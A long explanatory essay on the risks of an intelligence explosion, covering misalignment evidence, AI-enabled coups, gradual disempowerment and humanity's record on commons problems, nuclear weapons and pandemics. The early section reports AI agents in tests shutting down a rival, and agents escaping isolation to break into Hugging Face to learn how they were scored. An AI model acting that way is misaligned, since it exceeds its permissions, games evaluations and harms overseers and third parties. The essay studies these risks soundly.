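Faster research could also help with safety. AI agents already do well on some alignment problems, and if AI became superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it did at everything else, people would have more time to respond. Chan and colleagues take both possibilities seriously but note that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Safety research by AI helps only if people can tell whether the results are right, which is hardest when the AI doing the research may be misaligned.

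### Evidence from current systems

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, linked the change to the behaviour of models in tests. In one test, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Anthropic designed the tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show what the model can do but give little evidence of how often it would do such things in normal use.

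Anthropic's case that the risk is still low amounts to denying that several of the argument's premises hold for today's models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did have such a misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

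In October, METR published a review of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

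AI systems' limited ability is a protection, and an intelligence explosion would remove it first. That protection may already be shrinking. In November, after a separate investigation with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

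In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, supposedly in isolation from one another, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. That goal was short-term and modest, so it would be unwise to assume that only grand ambitions lead AI to ignore its limits. But the break-in was far short of a takeover, and people could investigate it afterwards.

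### Whether losing control would be worse

In a 2012 paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that an intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value if it is uncontrolled, but could benefit humanity enormously if it is controlled. If losing control does mean losing everything of value, the last premise is easy to defend, because almost any baseline in which people survive and have lives worth living is better. In Grace's summary of the standard argument, the outcomes that misaligned AI would aim for are also about as bad as an empty universe.

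Even the extinction version of the argument depends on comparing two risks, because people might also destroy themselves without superintelligence. Someone who expects a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic to end civilisation within a century has less to lose from an intelligence explosion than someone who expects civilisation to survive.

The comparison becomes harder if AI's goals would only be somewhat wrong. Grace points out that people already live with powerful corporations whose goals differ from theirs. A slightly misaligned superintelligence might leave people with a decent future, perhaps even a better one than they would have made for themselves, or with a mediocre one that they could never change. The less terrible AI's goals are likely to be, the more the case against an explosion depends on how well people would have governed without one.

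## Harm from speed and concentrated power, even if AI obeys

An intelligence explosion could do great harm even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. New weapons might arrive faster than governments could respond, and whoever owned the best AI might stop needing other people's cooperation.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine that everything people invented, discovered and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929. Scientists would have gone from discovering nuclear fission to testing an atomic bomb in about 200 days.

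If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

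Technology can speed up without anyone thinking faster or parliaments meeting more often. That would be as if the past century had brought the same inventions while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If people sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time.

The case for expecting something like this rests on growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the amount of research AI could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year and the supply of chips to run it was growing 2.5-fold. If AI's research effort equalled humanity's and kept growing at that rate, the combined total would rise about thirteenfold in the following year. This assumes that the trends last that long and that more AI effort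 can do the work of more researchers, which Naam disputes. Mathematics and computer science would also progress much faster than drug development, where experiments take time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress at this speed would require people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, with too little time to learn from mistakes. They don't claim that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. They point out that the last century was full of chaos and tragedy, but the world came out of it richer and freer.

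### What can wait for better AI

One reply is that people should work on alignment and leave everything else for later, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and the other problems wouldn't matter, while an aligned one could solve them better than people could. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, and they think nanotechnology will probably come late enough that most of the preparation can wait.

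Other problems arrive before superintelligence can help solve them. A politician or the head of a company might seize power with AI well short of superintelligence, and any later superintelligence would then work for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power for itself, because AI can more easily take over a country on behalf of people who already have some power there.

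Some opportunities will also disappear before superintelligence can help. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones they build later. They may make major new agreements about outer space around 2027, and the last one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and replacing a bad leader can take as long.

The United States and China could also both gain by agreeing now that whoever gets superintelligence first will share the benefits, because a country would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having it all. Once one of them has won, it will have no reason to sign such an agreement and little reason to keep one it has already signed, so the agreement helps only if the winner can't break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might one day enforce such treaties,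 but the two countries would need to trust the enforcement before they knew who had won.

Governments can sometimes postpone the problem. If they agreed not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, they could consult superintelligence about how to divide up space before anyone claimed it.

### Threats that spread by themselves

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads without help, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time.

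Suppose it takes a year to design a vaccine and another year to get it to everyone. If AI cuts the design time to a day, people are without protection for one year instead of two, so for any single outbreak AI helps the defenders. But attackers could also design a new virus every day, and each vaccination campaign would still take a year. Models that can help design a virus may also arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

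Defences that work against many viruses can avoid some of this delay if people set them up beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment and installing far-ultraviolet lamps indoors to kill germs in the air.

Computer security is a partial exception. Attacks and repairs are both software, so AI can speed up both, and Chan and colleagues think defenders could keep pace. But the people who run an organisation may be slow to install the repair. Defences are likely to fall further behind when people have to carry out more of the work themselves.

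### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers depend on other people, who can resist them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of the state could let someone seize or keep power with the support of fewer people. They cite Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups.

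A dictator with a completely loyal army of drones and robots could put down an uprising without asking any soldier to shoot. An insider might plant hidden instructions in a military's AI, or a leading AI company might build its own army. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the resulting regime could also last much longer than past ones, because it could copy its AI supporters unchanged, whereas human supporters grow old and change their minds.

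AI could also make dictatorships more competent. Dictators have usually preferred loyal but mediocre subordinates to talented ones, because the general who wins wars is also best placed to start a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* argues that AI could give dictators subordinates who are both capable and loyal. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of the federal government's operations within two years, and a Russian minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

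These announcements are better evidence of ambition than of ability. In China, a system called Zero Trust searched more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, who evidently still had enough power to resist. The essay's own objection to the dictators' plan is that they would still depend on engineers to build and maintain the AI. That is reassuring for now, but much less so in an intelligence explosion, because AI engineering is the first job AI would have taken over.

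Democracies also depend on human limits. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that such limits constrained earlier expansions of the American president's power, and that AI removes them. Chan and colleagues think checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn one country's modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first, even if the leading country had no plans to attack them.

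One protection against concentrated power is that rivals usually catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If they stayed four months behind while progress ran ten times as fast, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

Another protection would be AI that refuses some orders. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* reports that Anthropic, in the document setting out the values it wants Claude to have, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even Anthropic itself. The paper compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Such a rule might restore part of the check that human soldiers provide, but only if it works under pressure and the people planning a coup can't train a model without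 it. Complete obedience would remove the fear of AI pursuing its own goals, but it would make a coup easier because the AI wouldn't refuse to help.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that most people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

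States had a reason to pay for schools when they needed skilled workers to compete, and to extend political rights when they needed motivated soldiers. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would go elsewhere. Governments would depend on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to care whether their citizens were educated or content.

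Something similar has already happened in rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a new source of income like this if they are in place first.

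Competition could push even reluctant leaders in this direction. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide immediately, and armies face the same pressure. Companies that profit from replacing workers can then spend some of the profit lobbying against laws that would protect those workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are rich but have little say in what the economy is for, and a worse one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They don't think aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent this.

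In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson is not convinced by the argument that everyone would lose power. People would still own the companies and the chips. All income would go to human owners unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax at more than 50%. Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would compete so hard that they lost control, because truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power this way is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

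That guess comes from rough notes and depends on the leaders being able to agree. If they can't, a leader who insists on keeping people in charge may lose to one who doesn't. But Davidson is probably right that the argument works better for ordinary citizens than for the people at the top. This is little comfort to someone who owns no shares, and Davidson accepts that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials.

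Davidson also argues that people could respond to gradual problems as they appeared. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related objection that the scenario contains many kinds of feedback that make matters worse and none that slow them down, even though people who are losing influence tend to organise. But Jedlička doesn't expect this to go smoothly, because the expectation of superintelligence could cause serious conflict before it exists, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it.

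Both replies are stronger if change is slow. A movement that needs five years to change the law can do a lot about a shift that takes 30 years, but not much about one that takes two. Automated police could also make protest less effective.

### What the arguments assume about government

These arguments assume that people govern themselves tolerably well when change comes at its ordinary speed and would do much worse if it came faster. Both assumptions matter because faster change also has the advantage of leaving fewer years for other things to go wrong.

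Suppose a century of progress brings 20 dangerous inventions, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that causes other than advanced AI add a background risk of 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 26%. If the same inventions arrive within a decade and people handle each of them just as well, the chance falls to 19%, because there are fewer years of background risk. If haste triples the risk from each invention, it rises to 46%. The two speeds are equally dangerous when haste raises the risk per invention from 1% to about 1.4%. These numbers are made up, and they leave out any risk from I. J. Good's machine itself, but anyone who thinks speed is harmful has to believe that haste raises the risk per invention by more than enough to offset the shorter exposure to background risk.

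AI might not outpace institutions, because it would speed them up too. Chan and colleagues want governments to bring AI safely into policymaking and to write emergency plans. AI negotiators might reach agreements that people can't. For example, two countries could let them exchange secrets, report only the final deal and forget the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, a model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

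But leaders don't have to take good advice. They often choose advisers for their loyalty, and they might choose AI the same way. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that if officials' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. AI would probably speed up drafting and analysis much more than it would speed up agreement between people who want different things. Governments could avoid the delay in reaching agreement by letting AI make the decisions, but this is the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Davidson, however, thinks keeping humans in control could be a grave mistake if the AI is truly aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

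The other reply is that institutions already fail at the ordinary pace of change. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply an average of more than one nuclear close call a decade. Rules for AI also tend to come late. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026), regulators focus mostly on how companies deploy and monitor AI, and by then the effects of its design may be hard to undo.

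This makes the ordinary speed look less attractive, but it doesn't make a higher speed safe. A government that barely copes with one crisis a year will probably not cope with ten. The reason governments fail matters more, because it determines how much extra time would help. Time helps if they don't yet understand a danger or need years to pass a law. It helps much less if every country knows what to do and is waiting for the others to act first.

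The worry about concentrated power depends less on how well people govern. Voters can remove a bad government, and soldiers can refuse to defend it. Citizens of a badly run country therefore have good reason to keep these powers, even if a ruler with an automated army promises to run it better.

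## How well human institutions manage shared resources and shared dangers

People who think human government is dangerously bad usually point to overfished seas, a warming climate and nuclear weapons. All of these involve coordination failures, where everyone acts sensibly for themselves but ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. But people have also eradicated smallpox and begun to repair the ozone layer, so it matters which kinds of problem people fail at and whether they recover.

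### The tragedy of the commons

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the money from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage to the pasture. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Economists call such a pasture a common-pool resource, meaning one that many people can use and that overuse destroys.

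Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each cow earns $100 minus $1 for every cow on the pasture, because more cows means less grass for each. Together, the herders earn the most with 50 cows. If each keeps five, each earns $250. If one herder adds a sixth, every cow earns $49 instead of $50. That herder's income rises by $44 to $294, while the other nine lose $5 each, so the group loses $1. The others can reason the same way, and adding a cow stops being profitable only when everyone has nine and earns $90.

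Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". If the herders agree to a $50 fine for a sixth cow, nobody gains by keeping one. Dividing up the pasture would also work, but Hardin pointed out that people can't readily fence the air or the sea, so pollution needs laws or taxes.

### What communities manage by themselves

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that many communities avoid the tragedy without selling the resource or handing it to the state. One example in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids villagers from sending more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they can feed through the winter. Hardin's herdsmen never make such a rule because he assumed that anyone could use the pasture and nobody managed it. He later conceded that he should have written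 about "unmanaged" commons.

Communities sometimes manage shared resources better than governments do. In 1999 Ostrom and four co-authors compared 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. The government's systems had concrete and steel headworks, while the farmers built theirs from mud, stone and trees. Yet at the far end of the canals, where water is most likely to run short, farmers with their own systems grew the equivalent of 2.4 full crops a year, against 1.8 on the government's. In one place the government replaced five farmer-owned systems with a modern one, which has never reliably supplied more than two of the villages. The engineers had studied the canals but ignored the farmers' rules for sharing water.

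Ostrom looked for particular rules that worked everywhere and found none. She did find eight broader features, which she called design principles, that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
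4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger ones.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed about a hundred studies that tested these principles, and roughly two-thirds supported them. This is good evidence that ordinary people can govern themselves well, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do, because communities whose arrangements collapsed early have left fewer records.

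### Why the world is harder to manage than a village

A village can turn strangers away, but no country can keep another from using the atmosphere. A few dozen families who know one another can build trust more easily than billions of people with different interests. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a government can refuse to join until it gets special privileges. Ostrom and her co-authors add that villagers who ruined one pasture could once move to another, whereas people have only one planet to experiment on.

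*Design Principles for Global Commons* (Stern, 2011) argues that Ostrom's principles largely apply, with some changes, to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. Speed may be a bigger obstacle than size. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern) reports that local arrangements have lasted for centuries in stable communities sheltered from outside forces, but often fail when change is rapid. If larger institutions have the same weakness, they would be likely to fail during an intelligence explosion.

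### Fisheries

A fish stock is overfished when it has become too small to produce its largest sustainable catch. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates that about 10% of the world's marine stocks were overfished in 1974. The figure in its 2026 report is 37.6%, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). That is about two percentage points higher than in the previous report, though Wyke (2026), in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026*, notes that the FAO has updated its methods and added new stocks.

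The share of stocks at sustainable levels varies widely around the average. All 15 monitored stocks in the Antarctic are sustainable, but only 58 of 127 are in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Large stocks do better than small ones, so 72.6% of the catch comes from sustainable stocks. Tuna do especially well, with just over 91% of assessed stocks sustainable. This is surprising because tuna cross borders and boats from many countries fish for them, the situation Hardin thought hopeless. Governments jointly set catch limits for tuna through regional organisations, and the fish are valuable enough to justify the cost. After governments sharply cut the quotas for Atlantic bluefin tuna and enforced them, the species went from endangered to "least concern" on the international Red List in 2021.

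The collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland shows that coordination isn't the only problem. Canada had controlled most of these waters since 1977 and could set the catch limits itself. But its scientists overestimated how many fish were left, and politicians were reluctant to put people out of work. By 1992 the stock had fallen by about 99%. The government closed the fishery, around 30,000 people lost their jobs, and the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

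Manuel Barange, who heads the FAO's fisheries work, considers poor management a bigger problem than illegal fishing. Fish stocks usually grow where management improves. Even in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, fishing pressure has fallen by 30% since 2013 and the total mass of fish has grown by 15%, according to World Fishing. People seem to know how to stop overfishing, but they do it mainly where the catch is worth enough to pay for scientists and inspectors.

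### Climate and clean energy

Governments have done worse at limiting climate change. In the 2015 Paris Agreement they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme concluded that they can no longer avoid a substantial overshoot of 1.5°C. To keep the overshoot as small as possible, they would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. Their pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets.

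The outlook is also getting worse. A year earlier, UNEP expected pledges to limit warming to between 2.3 and 2.5°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that one UNEP author attributes the change to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. The gap between countries' pledges and their actions appears to have narrowed, but largely because the withdrawal led UNEP to stop counting the American pledge.

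Still, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, UNEP expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming. Part of the improvement comes from technology. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculates that electricity from new solar farms became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, and from onshore wind about 70% cheaper. Germany and a few other countries subsidised solar panels when they were expensive, and Chinese companies then learned to make them cheaply. No treaty set out to make solar or wind power cheaper. A country that builds solar farms because they cost less than coal plants is no longer making a sacrifice for others, so it doesn't need to trust them to do the same.

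Climate is one of nine "planetary boundaries" that Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. These are limits on environmental damage, beyond which they think the risk of large and possibly irreversible change rises. Others concern species loss, fresh water and fertiliser pollution. Katherine Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that people had crossed six of them, and in 2025 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research counted ocean acidification as a seventh.

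Critics doubt that some of these boundaries exist. Researchers at the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favours technological solutions, argued in 2012 that six of the nine have no known global threshold. In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar complaint about the biodiversity boundary, and worried that it would make damage short of the limit look acceptable. The damage is real with or without a threshold, but critics of human government would be wrong to treat "seven out of nine" as a measure of how close civilisation is to collapse.

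### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, another of the nine boundaries, has fared much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every UN member has since joined. They have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

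Members of the treaty restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and they help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Scientists also monitor the air for these chemicals. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again within a few years. Ostrom's irrigators detected and stopped cheating in the same way, on a local scale rather than a global one.

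Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, though. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were fairly cheap. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, citing American government estimates from the time, notes that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it more than $1 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancers, even if no other country acted. Most countries have never stood to gain that much, relative to the cost, from stopping their carbon emissions.

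### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The number of warheads has also fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

The same period had many false alarms. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had to decide whether a satellite warning of five incoming missiles was real. He reported a false alarm, and it turned out that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. In 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the case from which he could order a nuclear strike.

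These cases are hard to interpret. Somebody or something caught every error before anyone launched, which could mean that the system worked. Frequent false alarms are compatible with a low risk of war if several independent checks have to fail before one leads to war. But Petrov was not following his instructions closely, and another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning up, so institutions don't seem to deserve full credit for catching that error.

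Some of the institutions that reduced the danger have since disappeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) explains. The treaty had already weakened by then, since inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

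The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin announced that Russia and the United States both wanted new talks as soon as possible. In late September its spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no limits on weapons and laid out no steps towards setting them (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

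Each government has a reason for waiting. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China, which has more than 600 warheads, has long wanted the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make deep cuts first. The United States doesn't want limits that leave out China, whose arsenal has tripled since 2020. Russia offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. Each position is understandable, but together they leave all three countries free to build more weapons.

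There are some hopeful signs. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition before the Shenzhen meeting. The three presidents also reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That statement was also only words in 1985, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping to bring about the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which eliminated one class of missiles and cut the number of others.

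### Smallpox and COVID-19

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensive campaign against it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Despite the Cold War, the Soviet Union had proposed eradication and donated much of the vaccine, and an American, D. A. Henderson, led the campaign. The campaign cost about $300 million in the dollars of the time, or roughly a dollar for each person the disease had killed that century.

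The record on smallpox also includes failures. The last person to die of the disease, in 1978, worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. The Soviet Union secretly produced the virus as a weapon, and continued after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, a treaty that still has no inspectors.

Institutions handled COVID-19 very unevenly. The WHO estimates that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and several vaccines were in use before the end of the year, much sooner than most experts had expected. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccination prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in its first year. But rich countries bought up most of the early doses. Watson and colleagues also estimated that vaccines would have prevented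 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had met the international target of vaccinating a fifth of its population in 2021.

WHO's members tried to correct this with a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 after three years of negotiation. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would provide WHO with 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, and would donate at least half of that share. The negotiators left the hardest question, what countries get in return for sharing samples of a new virus, to a later annex. The agreement opens for signature only after governments adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. The United States, whose companies developed some of the most effective COVID-19 vaccines, has left WHO.

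### What survival can prove

Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of good government than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a fatal failure.

If 1,000 planets like ours each had a 1% chance of extinction every year, about 443 would still have inhabitants after 81 years. At 0.1% a year, about 922 would. Historians on every surviving planet would find no extinctions in their records, whichever risk their planet had faced. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper.

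Survival may still be evidence about the size of the risk. The philosopher John Leslie describes a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other result, but would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survivors have some evidence that the risk is low, since they were more likely to survive if it was. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Even if it is, survival in the example favours the lower risk by only about two to one.

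Nuclear war is different because it would probably leave survivors to record it. Its absence since 1945 is therefore close to ordinary evidence, but 81 years is a short record. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for 81 years, and it would have a 63% chance of one in the next hundred. The record is strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 3.6%, which would have given less than a 5% chance of 81 years without a nuclear war.

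The record for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes is much longer. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded in 2019 that the chance of humans going extinct from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, because humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. Engineered viruses and nuclear missiles have existed for too short a time for a similar calculation. For these dangers, near misses are probably more informative than survival, since people can count near misses.

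### Estimates of background risk

The danger of waiting for superintelligence depends on the risk from other causes, and estimates of that risk vary enormously.

The philosopher Toby Ord published one of the best-known estimates of existential risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He counts both human extinction and a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. He puts the risk over the next century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 30 for human-made dangers nobody has foreseen. With his smaller categories included, the risks other than AI add up to about 9% over the century, or 0.09% a year. He puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, which is nearly equal to all the other risks combined.

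The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced lower estimates. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events), who spent months trying to persuade one another and mostly failed. Here, a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. The table gives each group's median estimate.

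| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters' figures for extinction from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to less than 0.1%, roughly a hundredth of Ord's total for risks other than AI. Part of the difference arises because Ord also counts a permanent tyranny or collapse, which the tournament does not. Most of it is probably disagreement that no track record can settle. The institute later checked the forecasts that had come due and found the superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching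 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%, but it did so in July 2025.

Later forecasts cover narrower dangers. In a 2024 study by the same institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In 2025 the institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Background risk is therefore hard to separate from AI. If a pause came after such models were widely available, people would still face the higher risk.

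These disasters also differ greatly in size. A war that killed 10 million people would be terrible, but humanity would almost certainly recover from it. Someone who argues that waiting is dangerous because civilisation may end first has to use the much lower probabilities of extinction or permanent collapse.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Past performance would be a poor guide if future inventions were harder to survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If people could have built them from household materials, governments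 might not have been able to prevent the destruction of city after city. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

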